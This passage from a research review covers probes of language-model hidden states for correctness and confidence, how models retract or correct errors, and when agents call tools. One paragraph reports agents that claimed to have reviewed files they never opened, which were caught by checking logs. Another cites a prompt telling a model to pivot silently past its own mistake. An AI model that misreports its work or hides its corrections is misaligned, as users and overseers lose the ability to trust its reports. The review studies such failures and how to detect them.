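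A probe may also measure information that the token probabilities already provide. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the raw probe signal on average across 14 models. When token probabilities are already available, a probe will probably add much less than its AUROC suggests.

Testing on new datasets can show that a probe relies on one dataset's identifiers or categories, but not that it relies on something that accompanies correctness in almost every dataset, such as the model's own judgement of its answer.

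### When correctness and the model's judgement conflict

Lu tested for this in July 2026 by crossing correctness with the model's judgement, which gives four groups:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A | B |
| Incorrect | C | D |

Groups A and D differ in both correctness and endorsement, so comparing them cannot show which of the two a probe detects. Comparing group B (correct but not endorsed) with group C (endorsed but incorrect) can distinguish them. A probe that detects correctness should score B above C, while one that detects endorsement should score C above B.

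To fill the groups, Lu sampled eight answers to each question and kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. Lu then picked one right and one wrong answer at random, recorded the hidden state for each, and asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept a pair only if, for each answer, the probability of "Yes" was at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. The test therefore covers only high-confidence judgements on questions that the model sometimes gets right, and cannot show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

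The dataset had 5,549 maths problems and 17,856 questions about who played a character in a film. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. After selection, each combination of model and subject had between 362 and 2,775 questions, with 249 to 2,146 answers in groups B and C.

Lu computed the average hidden state μ of each group and built three directions from the averages:

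W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

W_meta = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

W_truth = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

W_meta contrasts endorsed with rejected answers, giving correct and incorrect ones equal weight. W_truth contrasts correct with incorrect answers, giving endorsed and rejected ones equal weight. Their sum, W_mix, contrasts correct, endorsed answers with incorrect, rejected ones. When W_mix scores the answers it was built from, the average score for incorrect, endorsed answers (C) minus the average for correct, rejected answers (B) is |W_meta|² − |W_truth|². The incorrect, endorsed answers therefore score higher on average than the correct, rejected ones whenever W_meta is larger in magnitude than W_truth.

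This usually happened after the early layers. Lu also built a direction the standard way, by subtracting the average of all incorrect answers from the average of all correct ones, without using the judgements. Lu then tested the direction from one subject on the other. In all eight combinations, it ranked wrong answers the model had endorsed above correct answers it had rejected, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87.

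The two separate directions transferred very differently. The table gives their AUROCs on groups B and C, averaged over the layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth. W_meta's AUROC measures how well it ranks endorsed answers above rejected ones, and W_truth's measures how well it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

| Model | Built on → tested on | W_meta | W_truth |
|---|---|---|---|
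| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.78 | 0.44 |

W_truth did little better on new questions from the subject it was built on, beating chance only for Llama-3.1-8B on maths. When Lu applied the directions to MMLU and TruthfulQA without refitting them, W_meta scored above 0.5 and W_truth below 0.5 in all 16 tests. Lu still found the gap between the two directions on maths and films after adjusting for answer length and probability, but did not find it with shuffled labels or random directions.

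A direction with no information about correctness would score about 0.5, so the scores below 0.5 need careful interpretation. On its own subject, W_truth scores B above C on average only if |W_truth|² is larger than W_truth · W_meta. If the two directions overlap and the judgement contrast is much larger, W_truth partly follows endorsement and scores C above B. The hidden states could therefore still contain information about correctness that the differences between group averages did not isolate. A classifier trained directly on B and C might find it, but Lu did not test such classifiers or nonlinear ones.

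Even so, an ordinary probe that works on a new subject may still be detecting whether the model endorses a claim rather than whether the claim is correct. That endorsement may come from familiarity or fluency, and a probe that tracks it would miss the false claims the model endorses most strongly.

### The confidence state after an answer

In Lu's study, hidden states predicted a judgement before anyone had asked for it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found where Gemma 3 27B forms a similar evaluation and how that evaluation reaches the model's stated confidence. Each prompt contained a trivia question, Gemma's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence and a final colon, after which Gemma wrote its rating.

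The evaluation appears in the hidden state at the line break. A token in these models can draw information through attention only from itself and earlier tokens, so that hidden state can reflect the question and the answer but not the request for a rating that follows.

In the first experiment, Kumaran and colleagues added "high-confidence" or "low-confidence" vectors at different tokens. Vectors added at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. Vectors added at the final colon worked best in later layers, 30 to 35. Vectors added one token after the line break or at the token just before the answer had no effect.

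The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with average values, which pushed stated confidence down to the lowest category. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in a single layer brought back part of the confidence. When they moved this state from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence answer on another question, the second answer's rating fell, although the text of its question and answer stayed the same. The state therefore probably holds more than the answer's content.

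The final experiment blocked attention between particular tokens in a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. When the colon could not attend to the line break, up to 21% of ratings changed. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and did so at earlier layers. Information therefore passes from the answer to the line break and then to the rating. It can also take other routes. With a longer prompt, blocking the direct link had no effect, probably because the information also passed through the hundred or more tokens in between.

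The same position mattered in Qwen 2.5 7B and in the reasoning model Magistral Small 24B. Disrupting the line break alone had little effect in Magistral, because the reasoning text carried the same information.

Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the state encodes an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. This does not show that the evaluation is more accurate than token probability, since average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.71). Probes could decode confidence and correctness even at tokens where steering had no effect, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information at that point.

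In a companion study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma to judge its answers to 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, a probe on the line-break state predicted whether Gemma would endorse each one with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of token probability and stated confidence. A flag based on this probe would mostly catch the wrong answers that Gemma rejects when asked, and miss the other two thirds, which it endorses.

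Correctness probes and stated confidence can use different parts of the hidden state. Tran cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction of a linear accuracy probe is nearly at right angles to the direction behind stated confidence.

### Whether a claim follows from supplied text

Everything so far concerns learned knowledge. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) isolates this knowledge by giving a model a single claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", with no question or document. Across nine datasets and three models, methods that used internal representations generally beat those based on token probabilities, although trained probes often lose accuracy on unfamiliar material.

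A probe for factual knowledge does not test whether a supplied document supports a claim. In an example from *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026), a model explained how to make sesame milk by grinding the seeds and mixing them with water, a plausible method that the supplied passages did not give. The model cited Passage 2, but tracing its internal computation linked the sentence mainly to two other passages and to the model's own earlier text. A good correctness probe might pass this sentence even though a check against the passages should flag it.

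*LLM Microscope* uses two internal scores to estimate how much an answer relies on the document. The external context score is the similarity between the hidden state of each output token and the average of the document tokens it attended to most. The parametric knowledge score measures how much the feed-forward networks, which the method treats as the source of learned knowledge, change the model's predicted next word. The method multiplies the second score by a constant to match the scale of the first, then subtracts the result from the first.

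Liu, Jain and colleagues tested this with documents that were correct, altered to contain a wrong answer, or irrelevant. Llama-3-8B answered 71% of TriviaQA questions correctly without a document, 89% with a correct one, 36% with an altered one and 58% with an irrelevant one. The combined score distinguished correct from altered documents better than asking the models for their confidence. But it measures reliance on a document, and a model can rely on a document and still misread it.

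Detectors designed to tell whether an answer follows from a passage can be poor at telling whether it is true. When Liu, Tang and Tung gave Qwen3.5-9B passages to read, two such detectors, ReDeEP and LUMINA, identified wrong answers with AUROCs of only 0.66 and 0.60 on the familiar datasets. A detector trained on correctness from hidden states alone reached 0.93. This comparison doesn't test ReDeEP and LUMINA at their intended job, but it suggests that measuring support and measuring correctness require separate scores.

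### Scoring each claim separately

Most of these probes give one score to a whole answer, but the probe in *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) finds the individual claims in an answer and scores each one. In the paper's example, a model writes that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. The probe gives an uncertainty score of 0.08 to "Polish physicist", 0.12 to "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 to "1901". The correct year is 1903.

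SpanUQ learns these scores from repeated sampling. For each prompt, the model writes one main response and 20 random alternatives. A judge model splits the main response into claims and decides whether each alternative supports a claim, contradicts it or does not mention it. The label is the share of contradictions among the alternatives that take a position:

u = contradictions / (supports + contradictions)

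If six alternatives gave 1912, twelve gave another year and two gave none, u would be 12/18, or about 0.67. The probe learns to predict u from the hidden states of the main response alone. After training it needs no sampling, which makes it 10 to 20 times faster than the sampling methods.

SpanUQ predicted disagreement between samples with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.94 on Mistral-7B and on Qwen3 models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. To test it against facts, Zhang and colleagues had people check 2,000 claims by Qwen3-14B, of which 18.6% were wrong. Removing the 20% of claims that SpanUQ scored as most uncertain lowered the error rate to 10.5%. Removing the same share using token entropy lowered it to 15.2%, and using stated confidence lowered it to 16.4%.

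Like semantic entropy, the labels miss errors that the model repeats consistently. If all 20 alternatives give the same wrong year, u is zero and the probe is trained to treat the claim as certain. In the human check, 5.8% of the claims in the group with the fewest contradictions were wrong, which gives some idea of how often this matters. Disagreement doesn't always indicate an error either, since 22.3% of the claims with high u were correct.

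### Whether hidden states contain more truth than the output

Some researchers think current methods extract only part of what a model knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues give the strongest evidence for this view in *Inside-Out* (2025). They measure knowledge of a fact as the share of answer pairs, one correct and one incorrect, in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states ranks the correct answer higher more often than any score based on its output probabilities.

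"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" describes a test of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B that sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. A linear probe ranked the answers better than all three output scores tested, which were the answer's probability, its length-adjusted probability, and P(True). The probe's relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 samples.

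*Revealing economic facts* (2025) also found that a linear model trained on a language model's hidden states, with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated statistics better than the language model's text did, especially the less common ones. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Critics reply that much of this knowledge is already in the output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, while the gap between the model's own scores for "YES" and "NO" reached 0.89 without a probe. "YES" always scored higher, but usually by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid, so requiring a larger gap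 for a "YES" raised accuracy to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was less than 0.01 higher than the gap's.

Gekhman and colleagues compared rankings, which do not depend on a cut-off, so a misplaced cut-off cannot explain their result. However, they trained their probe on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, while the output scores had no training, so part of the gap may come from what the probe learned about typical correct answers. Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models wrote their own answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible text matched or beat hidden-state probes on new data. Finally, the definition of hidden knowledge requires beating every possible output score, but Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with only three.

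In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states and outputs in 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. They took the difference between the average hidden states of correct and incorrect answers on 50 labelled questions and used it to pick answers. On each of three multiple-choice knowledge tests, this method did worse than the best output-based method for all 12 models, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points.

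TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, was the exception: the hidden-state direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. Models tend to repeat misconceptions consistently, so repeated sampling can miss these errors. But a direction built from the answers alone kept 96% of the accuracy, which suggests that the direction mostly detects whether the answer is a true statement in itself. The advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the outputs of larger models come to match this signal. The directions from the three knowledge tests were also nearly perpendicular to the one from TruthfulQA, so a probe trained on ordinary factual questions would probably have missed the signal.

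## Retracting or correcting a claim already made

Suppose a confidence signal flags the year 1912 in a draft sentence about an architect. The model can delete the year before the reader sees it. Once the reader has seen the sentence, the model can only add a retraction or a different year.

### What each repair tells the reader

Someone who receives the edited draft learns that the architect was born in Lyon, but not that the model originally included a year, so they can't look for evidence about the year. For the reader, removing the year has the same effect as abstaining.

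A visible retraction gives the reader more information, but it shouldn't claim more than the model knows. If a model has given the year 1912 and then writes "That year is wrong," it rules 1912 out. Usually it can only justify saying "I have no good grounds for that year," because an unsupported claim may still be true. If the model also corrects the claim, the reader has a new year to check.

Some corrections hide the error. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that has to continue an opening sentence that may be wrong. The model must write a short bridge to the right answer without using words such as "wrong" and "incorrect", and the prompt includes the instruction "Do NOT explain the mistake. Just pivot." The reader gets a better answer but has to work out alone that the opening was a mistake.

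A retraction may need to cover more than the original claim. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B answered SimpleQA questions. In 128 of 600 responses, the model stated a wrong fact and then made at least one more claim based on it. If a model says that an architect was born in 1912 and then adds that the architect turned 40 in 1952, retracting only the birth year leaves the second claim uncorrected.

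### How often models retract errors they can recognise

Yang and Jia measured how often models retract an answer without being asked to check it. Some of their questions set two conditions, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". Others named a celebrity's little-known parent and asked for the child. They kept only the wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked about them separately, and the right answers that it confirmed. They then placed each answer at the start of the model's response and let the model continue.

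They scored the results with two measures:

recall = wrong answers retracted / all wrong answers

precision = wrong answers retracted / all answers retracted

| Model | Birthplace questions: recall | Precision | Celebrity questions: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 0.90 | 15% | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 0.88 | 3% | 0.97 |
| Olmo2-7B | 13% | 0.99 | 1.5% | 0.88 |

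The models did not retract at least 74% of these errors, although they contradicted every one in other replies. When they retracted an answer to a birthplace question, the answer was usually wrong. Precision on the celebrity questions is less informative for Qwen and Olmo, because wrong answers made up 88% of Qwen's test set and 83% of Olmo's. Retracting at random would have given Olmo about the same precision.

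Recall also depends on the model's size and the wording of the question. Llama-3.1-70B retracted 53% of its wrong answers to the birthplace questions, about twice the rate of the 8B version. For the 8B version, changing "Name a footballer..." to "Can you name a footballer...?" raised recall from 26% to 46%. Asking "Which footballer...? Just name one" cut it to 6%. These rates apply to errors the model could in principle recognise. Recall for errors in general is probably lower, since a model often has no knowledge that contradicts its answer.

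### The belief probe

Ordinary confidence signals barely predicted which answers Llama-3.1-8B would retract. Token entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability at each token, had an AUROC of 0.52, and agreement across five repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.53. So a developer can't expect a model to retract a claim just because one of these signals flags it.

Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 trivia and science answers, with no data about retraction. Half the answers were correct, and GPT-4-turbo wrote the wrong ones. They call the probe's output the model's belief in its answer. On the birthplace and celebrity questions, this belief predicted poorly whether an answer was correct, but predicted much better whether the model would retract it. This fits Lu's finding that a probe built to detect correctness may instead detect whether the model endorses the answer.

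To test whether belief causes retraction, Yang and Jia built a steering vector from the correct and incorrect training answers and added or subtracted it at the last token of each new answer. Steering towards disbelief made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers on both sets of questions, while steering towards belief nearly eliminated retractions.

The effect depends partly on whether the model keeps writing. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B ended its sentence straight after the name in 74% of the birthplace cases, so it wrote nothing that could expose the error. Steering towards disbelief cut this to 0.2%, and the model often went on to give the person's birthplace or profession. Yang and Jia also added the word "is" after the name, which forces the model to continue. This raised recall from 26% to 57%, with a precision of 0.83.

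Stopping early is the main obstacle only in some cases. Adding "is" did not help on the celebrity questions, and Qwen2.5-7B retracted only 11% of its wrong answers to the birthplace questions even though it hardly ever stopped early. With "is" added, steering raised recall further, to 97%. To find out how, Yang and Jia copied parts of the steered computation into an unsteered run. Copying the attention weights, which control how much the model draws on the answer, barely changed recall. Copying the value vectors, which carry the information it draws, reproduced the full effect on the birthplace questions and much of it on the celebrity questions.

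The vector also had some effect on arithmetic. Yang and Jia collected 188 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B had got wrong and steered the model at its first mistake in each. Steering towards disbelief led to the right answer in 38% of cases, and steering towards belief did so in 18%. Nearly half of the recoveries may therefore come from disturbing the computation rather than from disbelief.

### The cost in true claims

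Steering towards disbelief shows what drives retraction, but it would be a bad remedy, because it makes the model withdraw right answers too. The birthplace test set for Llama-3.1-8B had 601 wrong and 601 right answers, so the precision and recall figures can be turned into counts:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 (26%) | 17 (3%) | 0.90 |
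| Steering towards disbelief | 557 (93%) | 523 (87%) | 0.52 |
| Steering towards belief | 4 (1%) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Steering guided by a correctness probe | 446 (74%) | 108 (18%) | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuning | 508 (85%) | 142 (24%) | 0.78 |

For the guided version, Yang and Jia trained a separate probe on Llama's own right and wrong answers. The probe was 82% accurate. They steered Llama towards disbelief when the probe classified an answer as wrong, and towards belief otherwise.

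For fine-tuning, Yang and Jia added "is the correct answer" to right answers in the training data and "is not the correct answer" to wrong ones. Recall also rose to 79% for Qwen2.5-7B and 85% for Olmo2-7B. After this training, the original belief probes tracked correctness better, and the original steering vectors still controlled retraction. Yang and Jia conclude that fine-tuning made the models' beliefs more accurate rather than just teaching them a phrase. But they trained and tested the models on the same kind of questions, so the gains may not carry over to other subjects.

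The precision figures also depend on an even split between right and wrong answers, so a method that looks precise on a balanced test can withdraw many true claims when the model is usually right. If only 200 of 1,000 answers were wrong and the models retracted each kind at the rates in the table, the original Llama would retract about 52 wrong answers and 23 right ones. The fine-tuned version would retract about 169 wrong answers and 189 right ones, so more than half of its retractions would withdraw true claims.

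### How a model can know better and still believe its answer

A model can give the right birthplace when asked for it and still believe an answer that contradicts it, partly because the two questions start from different information. To name a politician born in New York City, a model has to get from a city and a profession to a person, and Hillary Clinton, a former senator for New York, fits those cues well. A question about where she was born starts from her name, which leads to the right city. Models often learn a fact in only one direction. In an example that Yang and Jia cite, a model can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, more easily than it can name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

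Kumaran and colleagues compare producing an answer to recall in human memory, and judging a finished answer to recognition. Token probability reflects how strongly the question led to the answer. When judging, the model can compare the whole answer with the question. In their trivia experiment with Gemma 3 27B, token probability did not predict which of its own wrong answers the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), but stated confidence did (0.74). So the judgement seems to use information that token probability does not capture.

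Gemma's hidden state just after its answer shapes its stated confidence and also helps it tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Replacing the answer's tokens with average values removed this ability, and restoring that hidden state in a single layer recovered about three quarters of it.

A model recognizes mistakes least reliably when they are its own, since it tends to produce wrong answers that it also rates as plausible. Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma several answers to each of 1,929 questions. It endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, 11% of clearly wrong answers on the same topic and 2% of answers from an unrelated subject.

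Whose turn in the conversation contains the error also matters. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response. For instance, a model would correct a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but leave the same statement alone in its own response. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

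A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% after its own would have a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%.

This figure probably overstates how much the speaker's role matters in ordinary use, because Tsui inserted most of the errors deliberately and many were obvious. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Changing the speaker is therefore not enough for models to catch most natural errors. A model may lack the knowledge to detect the mistake, or may judge the answer equally plausible from either speaker.

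### Detecting an error and fixing it

A model can retract a claim once it detects a problem, but it also needs the right answer to correct the claim. Gemma's results show that a model can be much better at detecting errors than at correcting them. After Gemma had judged its own trivia answers, Kumaran and colleagues asked it for the right answer to each question, with its first answer and its verdict in view. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma always chose its most likely token, so the gain did not come from lucky sampling.

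This procedure reduced the number of errors by only about 15%, largely because Gemma endorsed 68% of its wrong answers. It changed 856 of its 1,764 wrong first answers (528 it had rejected and 328 it had just endorsed). Only about a third of the new answers were right, whether Gemma had rejected the old one or not.

Gemma's hidden state just after the first answer predicted its verdict almost perfectly, but was much worse at predicting whether a changed answer would be right. For the 856 changed answers, the hidden state's AUROC was 0.614, compared with 0.52 for stated confidence, and the visible signals combined did no better than guessing. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the hidden state encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix an error. But an AUROC of 0.614 is too low to decide reliably when to offer a replacement. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the hidden state's AUROC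 was 0.68.

When Gemma changed a wrong answer that it had not written, its new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time. Gemma had already answered most of those questions correctly, so it usually had the right answer available. By contrast, when it rejects its own answer, it has often already failed to find a better one.

If a model has grounds to doubt 1912 but no good alternative, it should retract the year without replacing it. A model that always offered a correction would, at Gemma's success rate, replace one wrong answer with another about two-thirds of the time.

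Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found a similar gap in older models solving school maths problems. GPT-3.5 identified 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed only 27% when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku identified 10% but fixed 29%. A model can fix an error without first identifying it, possibly because a request to check leads it to solve the problem again.

Rechecking can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, self-correction by five models without extended reasoning made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a fault that did not exist. Gemma mostly avoided this problem on trivia because it confirmed 98% of its right answers. Whether rechecking does more good than harm also depends on the kind of error. *Can LLMs Correct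 Themselves?* (2025) recommends unaided correction for faulty reasoning and outside evidence for factual mistakes.

### Reasoning models

Yang and Jia left out reasoning models because these models already retract often, commonly writing phrases such as "Wait, no, that's not right" in their reasoning. Tsui attributes this to training data. In several ordinary instruction datasets, the typical response contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that could introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical response contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

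Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Adding the word "Wait" after the inserted error often let other models match them, and it reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. But every item contained an error, so the results do not show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

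Reasoning models often reconsider an answer without correcting it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, wrote after first reaching an answer to a maths problem. In more than 90% of cases, the further reasoning kept the same answer or replaced it with an equivalent one. It turned a wrong answer into a right one in usually less than 2% of cases. Both figures include cases where the first answer was already right, so they understate how well the models handle actual errors. The extra reasoning took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

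Some corrections never appear in the reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On school maths problems, the models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their reasoning had ended in a wrong one. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, did so in 43% of the school problems and 82% of a harder set.

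The silent repairs mostly disappeared when the errors were the models' own. With no error inserted, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning ended in a wrong answer on 17.5% of the school problems, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases. As in Tsui's study, inserted errors make models look better at correcting themselves than they are.

A model can check a maths answer by working it out again, which it can't do for a birth year. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied factual claims instead, using questions about internet protocol standards. It traced the false claims that the model had introduced itself in reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. When the question had no false premise, the model corrected 42% of these claims, rejected 13% and adopted 46%. The final answers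 were therefore wrong even though the model had corrected or rejected more than half of the false claims.

These passages contained about twice as many explicit reflections as the reasoning behind correct answers, and the reflections often reinforced a false claim. When Lu and colleagues edited the reasoning to correct it, the model accepted 72% of the edits, but only 22.5% reversed the wrong outcome. The model often then introduced new errors. If an application hides the reasoning, its users see only the final answer, not these retractions.

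## Verifying a claim with a search or another tool

When a model retracts or corrects a claim on its own, it can use only what it has already learned, which is often not enough. When Gemma 3 27B replaced its wrong trivia answers, the new answers were right only about a third of the time. A search can supply the missing fact, but the model may fail to search, find a relevant source, read it correctly or edit the right part of its answer.

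### From a flag to a repaired claim

For the architect's birth year, verification has five steps:

1. A confidence signal flags "1912" but not "Lyon".
2. The model turns the flagged claim into a query that names the architect and asks for a year of birth.
3. A search tool returns passages, perhaps from a civil register or a biography.
4. The model or a second program judges whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. A passage about another architect of the same name has no bearing, however clearly it gives a year.
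5. The model keeps the year, replaces it with the one in the source, or drops it.

If no passage confirms or refutes the claim, the model can try another query. If it doesn't try one, the claim remains unsupported, and the model can still retract it or label it as uncertain.

Some methods run the same loop without a search. In Chain-of-Verification, which Huang reviews, a model writes questions about its own draft and answers them separately, so that the draft's wording has less influence on the answers. This can expose a mistake when the model knows the fact but a poor cue led to a wrong answer, as with Hillary Clinton's birthplace. It can't help if the model never learned the architect's birth year or learned the wrong one, because the draft and the later answers come from the same memory. A register entry can supply the correct year in either case.

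A program can check a model's claims about its own actions against a log, without a search. If an agent reports "I ran the tests and they passed", the program can look for the test command in the log, check that it finished and compare its output with the report. Smyth and colleagues used logs this way to find agents that claimed to have reviewed files they had never opened. However, a log can show that the tests passed, but not that they covered the code the agent had changed.

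### Predicting when a model needs a tool

A model can also decide to use a tool before it writes a claim. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, studied this decision with a benchmark called When2Tool. It has 18 kinds of task, each with three levels of difficulty. The tasks involve calculation, factual knowledge or following a procedure such as a computer program. An easy knowledge task is to name the capital of France, while a hard one is to answer a question about an invented entity that no training text could mention.

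The researchers had each model answer every task without tools. If the answer was wrong, they labelled the task as needing a tool for that model. They then recorded the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a linear probe on 900 tasks to predict the label from these states. On 2,250 new tasks, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B.

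The models' behaviour did not reflect this information. With no instruction about when to use tools, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models that tools were expensive cut an average of 0.46 calls per task, but it also reduced calls on hard tasks, and accuracy fell by 8.4 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues got a better result by using the probe to choose how each response began. If the probe predicted that the model could solve the task without a tool, the response opened with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it opened with a statement that the model needed one. The model wrote the rest of the response and could still do the opposite. This cut tool calls by 38%, or 0.48 calls per task, and accuracy fell by only 1.7 points.

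Results varied widely around that average. The Qwen models ranged from almost no change to a loss of about 4 points, Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, and Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, gained 5.2. The probe probably contributed little to that gain. Moving its threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 should have changed many of the opening sentences, yet accuracy stayed between 88% and 89% and the number of calls barely changed. When the researchers forced the 70B model to follow the probe, it did worse at every threshold than it did with no intervention.

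The probe did better than simpler signals in Qwen3-4B. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% with the model's yes-or-no answer to whether it could solve the task alone. Using the probability that the response would begin with a tool call gave 85.6%. Stated confidence was hard to use because so many scores were tied that three of the five thresholds tested gave identical results.

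The probe may partly be detecting how hard a task looks, since multiplying trillions looks harder than 12 + 7. Sun and colleagues trained another probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At one threshold, it did slightly worse than the original probe, with 82.2% accuracy and 0.469 calls per task, compared with 84.8% and 0.456.

The signal was weaker on ordinary factual questions, where difficulty is harder to see. For Qwen3-4B, probes trained on each of six public sets of search questions had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.84. The best threshold for one set cut searches by 56% and slightly raised accuracy. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the best threshold cut searches by only 6%, and accuracy fell from 44.8% to 42.0%.

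### Recognising the need and acting on it

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, used a stricter label. Each model answered every question ten times without tools, and a question counted as needing a tool if the model got it wrong even once. The researchers then offered a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, and recorded whether the model called the tool. The table shows the share of all questions on which the model either called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it did.

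| Model | Arithmetic: needless calls | Arithmetic: missing calls | Arithmetic: total | TruthfulQA: needless calls | TruthfulQA: missing calls | TruthfulQA: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 41.7% | 13.2% | 17.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 26.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 38.5% | 14.9% | 15.9% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 54.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% | 32.8% |

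Mismatches made up 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic decisions and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual ones. A general instruction to use tools more or less would not fix them, because whether tools are overused or underused depends on the model and the subject. Qwen3-8B, for example, used the calculator far too often but searched too rarely.

Cheng and colleagues found that probes could often predict from a model's hidden states whether it needed a tool. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On arithmetic, probes at many combinations of layer and token scored above 0.4, but far fewer did on TruthfulQA.

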